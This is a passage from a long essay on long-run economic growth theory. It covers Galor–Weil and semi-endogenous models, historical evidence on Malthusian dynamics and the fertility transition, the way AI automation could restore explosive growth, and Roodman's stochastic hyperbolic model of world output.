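| 2 | 2.03 | 1.03 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 0.99 | 31.2 |
| 6 | 2.02 | 0.99 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 30.1 |

The population peaks about 4% above its long-run size, shrinks for a few generations and settles where a = 2. The weight that parents put on children, γ, doesn't need an exact value for growth to become steady, but it does affect the growth rate. If γ were 0.25 instead of 0.225, the population would settle at a = 2.33 and technology would grow by 41% a generation instead of 30%.

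Growth levels off only if education can rise far enough. Galor and Weil mention in a footnote that there may be a limit to how much education a child can receive. Suppose the limit in the example were 5% of a parent's time. Families would never have fewer than 1.125 children, so the population would grow by 12.5% a generation forever, and the rate of technological progress would rise in the same proportion. It would go from 25% a generation at a = 2 to about 81% ten generations later, and keep rising. This is an explosive model by the definition used here, although output stays finite at every date.

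Lagerlöf rules out this outcome by assuming that a has a maximum. He presents this upper bound as part of the original model, but Galor and Weil's equation only requires each extra person to add less to progress than the one before.

The cap makes little difference to where Lagerlöf's simulation ends. With his parameter values, the number of children per parent is about 12.4/(1 + a), which equals one when a is about 11.4. This is also the maximum he allows for a, because he chose γ to give a constant population there. Without the cap, the population would overshoot and then settle at about the same size. If parents wanted more children, the population would grow forever, and only the cap would stop progress from speeding up with it.

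### The same percentage forever

The example explains why the population stops growing, but not why a constant population should keep improving technology by 30% every generation. After ten generations, technology is nearly 14 times better than at the start, so the same number of people, with the same schooling, must add nearly 14 times as much to it as their ancestors did.

Growth can level off in Galor and Weil's model because its equation for technological progress contains only education and population, not the level of technology. In Kremer's notation, φ = 1, which means existing technology helps inventors just enough to keep the percentage rate of progress constant when education and population are constant.

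This is a knife-edge condition. Suppose the population is constant and technology is improving by 2% a year. The rate stays at 2% only if φ is exactly 1. If φ were 1.1, the rate would rise to 2.9% after 150 years, and technology would become infinite after 500. If φ were 0.9, the rate would fall to 1.5% after 150 years and 1% after 500, and keep falling towards zero.

Over a century or two, growth looks fairly steady for any φ close to 1, so economists don't need the exact value to project incomes to 2100. But a small error in φ would overturn claims about the very long run.

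Growth can be unsteady without exploding or stopping. Groth and two colleagues study cases where the growth rate keeps falling but the level rises without limit. If φ = 0, for example, a constant population adds the same absolute amount to technology every year. If growth starts at 2% a year, technology triples in a century and reaches 21 times its starting level after a thousand years, by which time it is growing by less than 0.1% a year.

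### When families respond to slower progress

In a footnote, Galor and Weil give a partial answer to the knife-edge problem. In Charles Jones's 1995 equation, the long-run rate of progress depends on how fast the population grows rather than on how large it is. They note that with this equation, their model would have a stable steady state in which population and technology both grow at constant rates. If progress slowed down, education would become less valuable, parents would have more children, and the extra people would speed progress up again.

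We can check this in the example by making *a* increase with population but decrease as technology advances, in proportion to A^(φ−1). The table shows where the economy settles for different values of φ, using Lagerlöf's land exponent of 0.4.

| φ | Population growth, % a generation | Technology growth, % a generation | Income growth, % a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 11.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 27.9 | 9.2 |
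| 0.5 | 10.5 | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| 0 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 0 |

Growth is steady in every row, so steady growth doesn't require φ to be exactly 1 in this version of the model. But the population now has to grow forever on a fixed amount of land. The harder ideas are to find, the more of the gain goes to supporting extra people, until at φ = 0 none is left to raise income.

The model also assumes that parents above subsistence spend exactly the same share of their time on children however rich they become. If the share fell even slightly each time incomes doubled, it would eventually drop below the 15% needed for basic care of one child. The population would then shrink, whatever parents decided about schooling.

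### Why steady growth needs an exact assumption

Economists have found something like this in every model of steady growth. *Population and Ideas* (Jones 1998) describes the literature on endogenous growth as a search for the right linear equation, one in which something grows in exact proportion to its own size. Romer put that equation in technology, and Becker and colleagues put it in human capital.

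In 2007 Jakub Growiec proved that steady exponential growth requires at least one knife-edge condition. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, extended the result to other regular paths, such as the S-shaped logistic curve. In any such model, a tiny change in some parameter can ruin the long-run predictions.

This extension makes the criticism less damaging to steady growth in particular. A model requires an exact assumption to keep growth on any exact curve forever, presumably including von Foerster's. But explosive growth in general depends on a much less exact assumption. In the hyperbolic equation, any B above zero produces it, though each value gives a different curve.

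Roodman reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which technology, capital, population and human capital all grow when people reinvest output in them. The growth rate of each input depends on the levels of all the inputs, so growth stays constant only if the effects of rising levels cancel exactly. Otherwise, growth rates typically rise to infinity or fall until the inputs are just wearing out. Roodman illustrates this with two simulations whose starting values differ by about 0.3%. Growth explodes around 1800 in one, while the economy in the other falls into a poverty trap.

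This model can produce steady growth if at least one input grows at a constant rate set outside the model. This is the basis for Roodman's claim that such models produce steady growth only when economists put it in.

The claim fits Hansen and Prescott's model fully, but the Galor–Weil model only in part. Roodman lets the *level* of technology reduce population growth, as a rough stand-in for the shift towards education, and he acknowledges that Galor and Weil use the *rate* of progress instead. This matters because a brake that depends on the rate gets stronger whenever growth speeds up. In the example, this brake brings population growth to zero, even though Galor and Weil don't assume that it will. They do assume that the rate of progress doesn't depend on the level of technology, and that preferences make the time spent on children independent of income.

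### Growth that needs ever more researchers

Jones chooses the population equation as the linear one. Twice as many people have twice as many children, so exact proportionality seems more natural there than in the production of ideas.

The result is semi-endogenous growth. Start from the equation that Kremer borrowed from Jones, dA/dt = r × L^ψ × A^φ, with φ below 1, and treat L as the number of researchers. Dividing by A gives

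technology growth = r × L^ψ / A^(1−φ)

This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at ψ × n and the bottom at 1−φ times the rate of technology growth. So in the long run,

technology growth = ψ × n / (1−φ)

No parameter has to take an exact value here, but population growth, n, has to stay above zero. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) observe that permanent growth therefore depends entirely on population growth, since it is hard to think of anything else that could keep growing without people producing it.

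The evidence for φ below 1 is that research effort has grown enormously while growth has not sped up. Over the past century, populations rose, and the share of people doing research rose even faster. To measure this, Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, including Jones, compared the number of American researchers with productivity growth from 1930 to 2015 in a 2020 paper. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

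Roodman reports their estimate of 1−φ as 3.1. Each 1% improvement in technology therefore raises the number of researchers needed for the next 1% by about 3.1%. Once technology has doubled, maintaining the same growth rate takes about 8.6 times as many researchers.

If ψ = 1, the current world population growth of 0.83% a year would support technology growth of only about 0.27% a year. Actual technology growth has been much higher, and Jones finds that population growth was far from the only source of American growth over the past 75 years. A rising share of people in research can make up the difference for a long time, but not forever. On this account, the steady growth of the United States has been a long transition rather than a steady state, with several temporary sources of growth that happened to add up to about 2% a year.

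The estimate is also a problem for models that use one research equation for all of history. With a land exponent of one third, Kremer's population loop accelerates only if φ is above −2, and the estimate implies −2.1. If ideas had always become harder to find this quickly, population growth would not have sped up before 1800. Jones's simulation starting in 25,000 BCE used a φ of about 0.5, according to Roodman, so one of the two numbers must be wrong for part of the period. Ideas may have become harder to find only recently, or research by paid specialists may follow a different rule from the tinkering of farmers and craftsmen.

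Under the estimate, income in the Galor–Weil model's present form would sink back to subsistence. With a land exponent of 0.4, population growth of 1% a year lowers income per person by 0.4% through crowding, while the extra inventors raise it by only 0.32%. An economy that has mostly moved off the land, as in Hansen and Prescott's model, avoids this problem because crowding lowers its income per person much less.

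### Spreading research over more products

Some economists interpret the same evidence differently. In their models, a growing population creates more products, so the research effort on each product stays the same. Each product then improves at a constant rate, and total research can rise for decades without speeding up growth. Unlike semi-endogenous models, these models also predict steady growth when the population is constant.

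Bloom and colleagues tried to test this by looking at individual products. Keeping up the regular doubling in the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so for chips at least, the extra research was not just spread over more products.

Most of these models still need a knife-edge condition, that each product improves in exact proportion to what its makers already know. Peretto (2018) tries to remove this condition in *Robust endogenous growth*. Production in the model can rise more than proportionally with knowledge, which would normally make growth explode. Yet income per person settles into steady growth for what he calls a "thick set" of parameter values. He also shows that the economy reaches this path from any starting point.

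Growth levels off in these models because the entry of new firms responds to profits. *Super-robust endogenous growth* (Massari and Peretto, 2026) develops this explanation for increasing, constant and decreasing returns. When returns are increasing, better knowledge makes firms more profitable, which attracts new firms with new products. Each firm's share of the market shrinks, so it earns less from research than it otherwise would. When returns are decreasing, fewer firms enter and each keeps a larger share of the market. In both cases, entry adjusts until the return on each firm's own research is constant.

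Peretto's model is the most direct reply to Roodman, because its steady growth comes from firms' decisions and doesn't need a parameter to take an exact value. But growth stays steady only because the model makes another strong assumption, that firms keep adding products even when people would be better off with fewer products and more research on each. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* objects that output in the model could become infinite if the range of products shrank quickly enough. Concentrating research on fewer products would bring back increasing returns. If a government or a dominant company could profit from narrowing the range, growth might not stay steady.

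Neither model has a Malthusian past or a demographic transition. Combining this kind of market with parents' decisions about children might produce a unified model in which growth levels off more robustly than in Galor and Weil's, but only if growth in the number of products absorbs most new research.

### A shrinking population

Economists have usually asked what happens if the population is constant or growing. But women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, too few to replace the population. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline.

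*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) shows that a permanent decline in population would be worse than slow growth. In standard models where growth comes from ideas, living standards stop rising while the population gradually vanishes.

The research equation shows why. Suppose that the number of researchers falls at a constant rate d and that technology growth starts at rate g. From the equation with ψ = 1, technology never improves by more than a factor of

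(1 + (1−φ) × g/d)^(1/(1−φ))

With g at 2% a year, d at 1% and Bloom and colleagues' value of 3.1 for 1−φ, this comes to 1.9, so technology would less than double. Technology would still stagnate if φ were 1, because its growth rate would fall in proportion to the number of researchers, but the limit would be a factor of about 7.4.

In the Galor–Weil model, a decline like this corrects itself. With fewer people, technology advances more slowly, so schooling becomes less useful and parents have more children again. In the example, fertility falls to only about 1.5% below replacement before it recovers, and many rich countries are already much further below. It also seems odd to count on a recovery that depends on education losing its value. If birth rates have fallen for reasons that have little to do with the speed of technological change, such as women's wages or the cost of housing, slower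 progress would give parents no reason to have larger families.

### Machines that do the work of people

Each of these endings depends on the same break in the old feedback loop. After the demographic transition, more output no longer led to more people. Davidson argues that artificial intelligence could restore this loop. If machines could do everything workers and researchers do, society could use extra output to build more of them, so labour could again grow with output.

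The case for explosive growth is strongest if machines replace people in both production and research. Output is then A × K, where A is technology and K is capital, including the machines that do people's work. With a fixed saving rate, capital grows at a rate proportional to A, so better technology makes capital grow faster, and more capital supports more research. In Roodman's equations, growth tends to explode when every input can be accumulated, however hard ideas are to find. Adding a fixed stock of natural resources, with an exponent of 0.1, weakens this result only slightly. Growth would still explode unless φ were below −9, and Roodman's version of the estimate by Bloom and colleagues is about −3.

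*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, traces Davidson's projection to this A × K equation, in which extra capital never runs into diminishing returns. That is a strong assumption, but with constant technology the equation gives only steady growth, at a rate equal to the saving rate times A. The explosive growth comes from adding research that machines can also do.

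Automating research alone has a weaker effect. Suppose people still do the work in production, and capital has an exponent of one third in the production function. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 1.5%, which pays for 1.5% more machine researchers. If the next 1% improvement takes 3.1% more research, progress slows down. This feedback loop would be stronger if machine researchers became cheaper much faster than other goods, as computing has, and weaker if adding more of them at once led to much duplicated work.

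The main objection to a rapid explosion is that the tasks machines can't yet do would hold back growth. Suppose output requires many different tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, is low, at 0.5. Unlimited machine output in nine tenths of the tasks would then raise total output only tenfold if the number of people on each remaining task stayed the same, or a hundredfold if everyone moved to the remaining tasks. Further growth would depend on how quickly people improved at those tasks.

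Jones and Tonetti build such "weak links" into a model in which automation spreads gradually through both production and research, with parameters based on past automation. Growth accelerates, but very slowly, because slowly improving human labour holds back output even after machines have taken over most tasks. Their result depends on people remaining necessary for some tasks for a long time, and on automation continuing at a similar pace to the past. If machines could do the last tasks soon after the others, labour would no longer limit growth, and only inputs such as land, energy and raw materials still could.

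## Historical evidence for the parts of the theory

In the Galor–Weil model, growth can level off because parents respond to faster technological change by having fewer, better-educated children. The historical evidence for this response is mixed. The evidence is much better for the Malthusian regime, in which better technology and land mostly led to denser populations. There is also fairly good evidence that English productivity began to rise well before the Industrial Revolution.

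### Denser but not much richer

If the Malthusian account is right, a country with advanced technology in 1500 should have had more people per square kilometre than other countries, but similar incomes. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), Ashraf and Galor tested this prediction across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500.

A larger population may also improve technology, so a correlation between technology and population density would not show which caused the other. Ashraf and Galor therefore measured how long ago the people of each country took up farming. Societies that farmed early had a head start in writing, metalworking and transport, and they were still ahead in the years 1 and 1000. When farming began depended partly on how many local plants and animals people could domesticate, which later population growth could not have affected. The comparison also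 allows for land quality, latitude, access to water and differences between continents.

The table shows the percentage difference associated with having farmed for 1% longer. The number of countries is in brackets.

| Year | Population density, all countries | Population density, countries with income data | Income per person, same countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 (128) | 1.01 (29) | 0.11 (29) |
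| 1000 | 1.48 (142) | 0.83 (26) | 0.07 (26) |
| 1500 | 1.09 (147) | 1.34 (31) | 0.16 (31) |

For the 31 countries with income data in 1500, a farming history twice as long was associated with about 2.5 times the population density but only 12% more income. Land that was 1% more productive supported 0.58% more people, but income was only 0.04% higher. Neither income effect is statistically distinguishable from zero.

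Ashraf and Galor also compared changes over time, which removes the effects of any permanent differences between countries. Countries whose technology improved more between 1000 BCE and 1 CE had larger increases in population density over the following thousand years, but not larger increases in income.

The results for density are much more reliable than those for income. The income estimates come from Maddison, who put the average for every region of the world at $400–450 a year in the first millennium, leaving very little variation for technology to explain. If Maddison had assumed that everyone lived near subsistence, the test would partly confirm his assumption. He said he had not. When countries with more income data get more weight, the results for the years 1 and 1500 hold up, while the effect for the year 1000 becomes borderline significant but is still small. The samples are also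 too small to rule out a moderate effect on income. For 1500, the margin of error includes a rise in income of about a third from a farming history twice as long.

This study tests whether better technology supports more people, but not whether more people produce better technology. Kremer's comparison of regions cut off by the sea is still the closest thing to an experiment on the second question.

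### A slow response to income

Malthusian stagnation also requires population to grow faster when people are better off. In England, marriage rates rose and fell with real wages between 1551 and 1801, and richer households in the early 17th century had more surviving children, according to studies that Galor cites. But population growth seems to have responded weakly to living standards.

In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson used English wages and population from 1250 to 1870 to estimate how strongly population growth responded to income. They found that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only about 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points a year. In the earlier numerical example of the Galor–Weil model, a 10% rise in potential income raised it by 2 points a year. The model's sharp subsistence cutoff therefore makes parents respond far more strongly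 to income than the English seem to have done.

With such a weak response, a population takes a very long time to recover from a plague. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the half-life, the time population takes to make up half of its loss, is 116 years if they allow for changes in how many days people worked, and 354 years if they assume that working days stayed the same. In the second case, the estimated response is so small that they can't rule out zero. Two earlier studies of England found half-lives of 107 and 431 years.

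Valencia's population also recovered very slowly after Spain expelled the Moriscos, Muslims who had converted to Christianity, in 1609. Galor lists the study of Valencia, along with research on China, Germany, Italy, Scandinavia and elsewhere, as support for Malthusian dynamics. Bouscasse and colleagues cite it as evidence that those dynamics were slow. The two readings are compatible, because population can move in the direction Malthus described and still take centuries to adjust.

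If population responds slowly to income, steady productivity growth raises income a long way before population grows fast enough to stop the rise. Estimates that allow for changes in days worked imply that productivity growth of 3% a decade would eventually double the pre-industrial wage, and growth of 6% a decade would quadruple it.

This could explain long periods of prosperity such as Song China and the Dutch golden age. An economy could become several times richer without leaving the Malthusian regime, and if productivity stopped growing, wages would fall back over several centuries. Kremer's extended model, in which income rises gradually, fits this evidence better than his simple one.

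### When English productivity began to rise

Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity in this period, since they rose after the Black Death simply because workers had become scarce. Bouscasse and colleagues correct for this with an equation that relates wages to population:

log wage = log productivity − α × log population + a constant

The parameter α measures how much crowding lowers wages. Its estimate comes from comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, on the assumption that the plague was the main cause of the changes between those decades. The 1350s are left out because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages down. The estimated α is 0.70, so losing 1% of the population raised wages by about 0.7%.

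Once α is known, productivity can be calculated from wages and population. By 1630, both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which suggests that productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. Over the 17th century, population and wages both rose, so productivity must have been rising too.

The next table gives results from a fuller version, which also allows for capital and for the declining importance of land after 1760. The ranges cover 95% of the estimated probability.

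| Period | Productivity growth, % a decade | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1250–1590 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| 1600–1800 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 1810–1860 | 5 | 3 to 8 |

The year 1600 is the most likely starting date, though in the simpler version there is a 27% chance that growth began after 1680. Other researchers have produced quite different histories. Gregory Clark's estimates, based on wages, rents and returns on capital, put productivity in the mid-19th century no higher than in the 15th. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in output per person from 1270 onwards. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of their disagreement with Clark to an error that created a false drop of about 22% in the 1540s in the better-known version of his series. The share of English workers in farming began its long decline around 1600, which supports that starting date.

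Bouscasse and colleagues allow average growth to change only in steps, and they fixed the 1810 step in advance. Their three growth rates would therefore look like two sudden breaks even if growth had accelerated smoothly. In the simple version, growth rises from 3.2% a decade in 1600–1640 to 4.2% in 1640–1680 and 4.5% in 1680–1810, which looks fairly gradual. Before 1600, the margin of error easily includes the 0.4% a decade that Kremer's population figures imply for 1200–1500, so we can't tell from the English data whether productivity was growing very slowly or not at all.

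The estimates count against a theory in which nothing changed until a shock around 1800, but they don't show that a growing population caused the change. If productivity growth were proportional to world population, as in Kremer's simple model, it should have been about 1.8 times as fast in the 1830s as in 1700. The central estimates rise by a factor of 2.5, although the ranges are wide enough to allow a smaller increase. Growth in a single country can also speed up for reasons specific to that country. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest several that fit the date, including printing, rising literacy, overseas trade and Henry VIII's seizure of monastic land.

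The break around 1810 also becomes much smaller once Bouscasse and colleagues allow for coal. Energy had previously come mostly from animals, people and firewood, all of which needed land to grow food or trees. Between 1700 and 1850, energy from coal in England and Wales increased twentyfold, while energy from all other sources rose by about 70%. They estimate that the exponent on land in the production function fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860. If they assume that it stayed constant, estimated productivity growth after 1810 is 16% a decade instead of 5%.

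This favours one feature of Hansen and Prescott's model, in which the economy escapes crowding by moving to a technology that doesn't need land. Galor and Weil keep the importance of land constant, so in their model the same change would have to come from faster technological progress. That matters for the rest of their theory, because faster progress makes schooling worthwhile.

Land still mattered enough in the 18th century for population growth to hold wages down. Between 1730 and 1800, real wages in England fell slightly even though productivity was rising. On these estimates, rapid population growth is enough to explain the stagnation, which Engels blamed on capitalists keeping the gains of early industry. This fits a post-Malthusian regime in that better technology still led to more people, though English workers at first saw little of the rise in income that the theory also predicts.

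### Did industry need educated workers?

The most common objection to the Galor–Weil account is that formal education seems to have mattered little when industrialization began. Literacy among English men stayed at around 65% during the first phase of the Industrial Revolution, roughly 1760 to 1830. Even in 1841, only 4.9% of male workers and 2.2% of female workers had jobs that strictly required literacy. Most people learned their trade at work, and child labour was valuable.

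Galor accepts all this. In his account, industry began to need educated workers in the second phase, from about the middle of the 19th century, and this need later brought down birth rates. English schooling did expand at about the right time. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11% in 1855 to 25% in 1870 and 74% in 1900.

It is harder to show that industry caused this expansion. Job advertisements required literacy more often from the 1850s. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, British manufacturers dominated only 10 of 90 classes of goods, and one juror reported that the leading continental countries had good systems of industrial education while England had none. Manufacturers lobbied for public schooling, and Parliament spent nearly twenty years investigating the connection between science, industry and education.

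Galor also argues that workers did not win these schools by getting the vote. Working-class voters became a majority in all urban counties only in 1884, after the main education acts of 1870 and 1880. In France, more than half of children were in primary school before nearly all men gained the vote in 1848.

But governments also had other reasons to build schools. Prussia made education compulsory in the 18th century, before it had much industry, largely to unify the state, but it enforced the law poorly. In the United States, 89% of white people could read in 1870, before the main rise in industry's demand for skills. So schooling could spread for religious or political reasons, whereas in the Galor–Weil model parents pay for it because technology is changing quickly.

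If employers in 19th-century Europe had urgently needed educated workers, we might expect the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers to have widened. The evidence is poor, but there is no clear sign that it did, which is another problem for the theory. Galor replies that the return to education depends on supply as well as demand. Public schools made education cheaper and increased the number of educated workers, which could have kept the return flat even as demand rose.

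The argument is sound, but it makes the theory harder to test, because growing demand could be consistent with a rising, flat or falling return. To find out whether demand grew, economists need evidence that doesn't depend on wages, such as which places adopted new industries.

In *Education and Catch-up in the Industrial Revolution*, Sascha Becker, Erik Hornung and Ludger Woessmann (2011) linked schooling in 334 Prussian counties before industrialisation to factory employment in 1849 and 1882. Counties with more schooling developed more industry outside textiles in both the early and later phases of industrialisation. Education may therefore have mattered more in countries that were adopting British technology than in Britain. This is evidence that schooling helped industry, but the theory's explanation of falling birth rates also requires that industry increased schooling.

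### Fewer children and more schooling

The model also depends on a quantity-quality trade-off, in which parents have fewer children when education becomes more worthwhile. The best-known historical test comes from Prussia before birth rates fell. In *The Trade-off Between Fertility and Education* (2010), Becker, Francesco Cinnirella and Woessmann used the 1849 census to compare the same 334 counties. Women had fewer children in counties where more children went to school.

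Schooling could have led parents to choose smaller families, or smaller families could have left more money for schooling. To separate these effects, the three economists looked for factors that should influence only family size or only schooling. For family size, they used each county's ratio of men to women, which affects how many people marry. For schooling, they used inequality in landownership, because large landowners had little interest in educating farm workers. They also used distance from Wittenberg, where Luther began the Reformation, because Protestants wanted people to be able to read the Bible.

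The results suggest that schooling and fertility influenced each other. Fertility also fell more between 1880 and 1905 in counties that had more schooling in 1849. The same economists used even earlier data in *The Effect of Investment in Children's Education on Fertility in 1816 Prussia* (2012) and found that more schooling lowered fertility.

This is good evidence that Prussian parents faced a trade-off, but the method assumes that distance from Wittenberg affected family size only through schooling. If Protestants also had different attitudes to marriage or birth control, some of the apparent effect of education would come from religion. And since the trade-off already existed in 1816, it can't by itself explain why birth rates fell about sixty years later. Something must have made education more attractive or large families less attractive in the meantime.

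Researchers disagree about whether family size affected children's education and occupations in England. Marc Klemp and Jacob Weisdorf (2019), in *Fecundity, Fertility and the Formation of Human Capital*, used the time between a couple's marriage and first birth as a sign of how easily they could conceive. Couples who conceived less easily had fewer children, and those children were more likely to become literate and enter skilled occupations. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins (2016), in *The Child Quality-Quantity Tradeoff, England, 1780–1880*, found that family size made no difference to children's education or occupation.

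Studies of modern families often find little effect too. In *The More the Merrier?* (2005), Sandra Black, Paul Devereux and Kjell Salvanes used records of the whole population of Norway. Children from larger families had less education, but controlling for birth order almost eliminated the difference. But Norway has free public schooling, so an extra child there takes less away from the others' education than it would have in a poor 19th-century family.

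These studies also test the less important direction of the trade-off, which is whether an extra child reduces the education of the others. The theory needs parents to have fewer children when education becomes more rewarding. Hoyt Bleakley and Fabian Lange (2009) came closer to testing this in *Chronic Disease Burden and the Interaction of Education, Fertility, and Growth*, using a campaign against hookworm in the American South around 1910. The disease left children tired and anaemic, so getting rid of it made their schooling more productive. In the areas that had suffered most, school attendance rose and fertility fell. This supports the way parents behave in the model, though better health, rather than new technology, changed the value of education here.

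### Why birth rates fell when they did

Demographers have often explained the fall in birth rates by the fall in death rates, since parents need fewer births if more of their children survive. Galor's main objection is the timing. English death rates began to fall about 140 years before birth rates did, and in Sweden and Finland the gap was nearly a century. For much of those 140 years, English birth rates rose. The average number of daughters who survived to childbearing age increased from about 1 per woman in 1740 to about 1.5 just before birth rates began to fall.

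Better survival also explains the fall in births more easily than the fall in surviving children. English women had 4.94 children on average in 1875 and 2.4 in 1920. If parents had still wanted 1.5 surviving daughters and a similar number of sons, they would have needed about three births even if no child died. Lower mortality could therefore explain up to about three quarters of the fall in births, but families also ended up with fewer surviving children.

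This helps to reconcile Galor's argument with estimates that give mortality a large role. In *A Model of Historical Evolution of Output and Population*, Bar and Leukhina (2005) attribute 60% of the fall in England's fertility rate to lower mortality among the young. Their later paper, *Demographic Transition and Industrial Revolution* (2006), also finds that mortality had a significant effect on birth rates and that productivity had almost none, though it attributes nearly all of the rise in income to productivity. Population growth depends on surviving children, so lower mortality can explain much of the fall in births without explaining why population growth slowed. It could explain more if parents had previously had extra children as insurance against deaths and stopped when survival became more certain.

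Jones uses the other common explanation, rising income. Galor objects that countries with very different incomes began their fertility declines in the same decade. The table compares four of these countries. The last column comes from a study by the demographers Ansley Coale and Roy Treadway, which Galor cites.

| Country | Income per person when the decline began, % of England's | Births per woman | Year when fertility had fallen by 10% |
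|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 4.94 in 1875, 2.4 in 1920 | 1892 (with Wales) |
| Germany | 57 | 5.29 in 1885, 2.26 in 1920 | 1888 |
| Sweden | 48 | 4.51 in 1876, 1.77 in 1931 | 1902 |
| Finland | 36 | 4.96 in 1876, 2.4 in 1931 | 1912 |

If fertility fell whenever income passed a certain level, England should have been far ahead of the others. Germany is the clearest counterexample, because it completed the first 10% of its decline before England did, with little more than half the income. But in the last column, the declines look less simultaneous than Galor suggests. Sweden reached the same point ten years after England, and Finland twenty years after. Across Europe, the dates range from 1881 in Belgium to 1922 in Ireland. Income therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it may have affected how quickly fertility fell. However, in data for many countries from 1870 to 2000, higher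 income goes with *higher* fertility once researchers allow for mortality and education.

The near-simultaneous start is also a problem for Galor's own explanation. Finland had much less industry than England in the 1870s, yet if industrial demand for skills caused the fertility decline in both countries, that demand must have become strong enough at about the same time. Parents might have been responding to opportunities they expected, or to schools that governments had built for other reasons, but if schools were the cause, the link with technology is weaker.

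The order of events fits the theory better in poorer countries. Average schooling in Africa rose from 1.56 to 2.44 years before fertility began to fall around 1980. In Asia and Latin America, the available data show schooling rising and fertility falling at the same time. But many other things also changed in these decades, including the availability of modern contraception.

France is the hardest case for the education account. French fertility began to fall in the second half of the 18th century, about a hundred years before England's, although England industrialised first. As late as 1832, only 30% of French children aged 5 to 14 were in primary school. Galor calls France an anomaly and points out that its fertility had a further large decline from 1865 to 1910, when its neighbours' fertility also fell. The theory may fit that later decline, but it doesn't explain the first hundred years.

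Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg (2022) treat France as the place where Europe's fertility decline began, instead of as an exception. In *Fertility and Modernity*, they compare when fertility fell in different parts of Europe between 1830 and 1970 with how closely the local language was related to French. Fertility fell earlier in places closer to France in language and culture. They conclude that people learned new attitudes to birth control from societies similar to their own. Regions with more education and lower infant mortality also had lower fertility, so their results don't rule out the other explanations.

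A court case provides more direct evidence that ideas could change behaviour quickly. In 1877, the British authorities prosecuted Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for publishing a book about contraception, and the trial publicised the subject widely. Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon (2023), in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, found that fertility then fell in Britain and, relative to their neighbours, among families of British origin in Canada, the United States and South Africa. The neighbours lived in the same local economies, so a change in the demand for skills can't easily explain the difference.

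Cultural diffusion could explain why countries at different stages of development changed at similar times. It doesn't fully explain why parents wanted smaller families once they knew they could choose family size. Schooling may have been the reason in many places, as the Prussian evidence suggests. But if the spread of ideas determined when parents acted on that reason, we can infer little from the date of the demographic transition about how fast technology was changing at the time.

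## Comparing the fit of unified and explosive models

A unified model and an explosive model can give identical descriptions of the ten thousand years before birth rates fell. Both can start from the feedback loop between population and ideas, with the same equations, parameter values and random shocks. They then differ only after fertility starts to fall, when extra output stops leading to extra people in the unified model but the loop continues forever in the explosive one.

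Statisticians compare models by their likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the model were true. For a historical series, the likelihood is a product with one factor for each step from one date to the next. Before the switch operates, both models give every step the same probability, so those factors cancel when we divide one likelihood by the other. An economist who began by thinking the two models equally plausible should therefore still think so after studying all the data from before the switch.

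Very little data can help choose between unified and explosive models. Roodman's main series has 36 estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, which give 35 steps from one estimate to the next, and 25 of those steps end in 1870 or earlier. Davidson dates the demographic transition to about 1880, which leaves ten steps. For the world as a whole, the transition came later, since population growth didn't peak until the early 1960s, and only six steps come after that.

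The early data still matter indirectly, because they help to show how strong the loop was and therefore how fast the world should be growing today if the loop were still running. They can also count against a model that explains the past differently, such as Hansen and Prescott's, in which farm technology improves at a fixed rate. But a good fit before 1870 is not evidence that growth will explode, because the model with the switch fits those years equally well.

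### Roodman's random-growth model

Most people who have fitted hyperbolas to history drew a smooth curve and treated the gaps between the curve and the data as errors. Roodman makes the shocks part of history instead. A plague that reduces output also slows later growth, because growth depends on the level of output. The equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2) dW

where Y is gross world product. The first part is the hyperbolic equation with an added term, δ, for knowledge and equipment that wear out. In the second part, dW is a random shock that arrives at every instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

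The model gives a probability distribution for output at any later date. To calculate it, Roodman works with X = Y^(−B), which follows an equation that finance researchers had already solved. X reaches zero when output becomes infinite, just as the reciprocal of population does in Kremer's simple model. Roodman then chooses the parameter values that make the observed series most probable, giving the oldest estimates about a third as much weight as modern ones.

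The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so it is clearly above zero. With output in billions of 1990 dollars, s is about 0.00015. At these values, the central growth rate is about 0.02% a year at the output level of 10,000 BCE and about 7% a year at that of 2019. In the model, starting from 2019, output has a 50% chance of becoming infinite by 2047 and about a 1 in 10^69 chance of never doing so.

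Large errors in the ancient data would change these results only slightly. When Roodman cut the oldest figures by almost two thirds and later ones by progressively less, B fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050. Raising them in the same way gave 0.62 and 2043. The treatment of recent data matters more. Roodman prefers one observation per decade after 1950, because short-term ups and downs in annual figures could hide the long-run trend. With annual figures, B is 0.43 and the median date is 2073.

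Roodman formally tested the hyperbolic model against only one alternative, exponential growth at a constant average rate with random shocks. The hyperbolic model's likelihood was about 25 trillion times higher. This is strong evidence that growth accelerated, but most unified models also predict acceleration, and the test does not show whether it stopped.

### Too slow, then too fast

To check where the model goes wrong, Roodman also fitted it only to data up to 1700. That version gives about a one-in-ten chance (p ≈ 0.1) of output at least as high as that observed in 1820. In similar checks for later dates, each using only earlier data, output stays high relative to the forecasts through the first century of the Industrial Revolution and is low from 1960 onwards.

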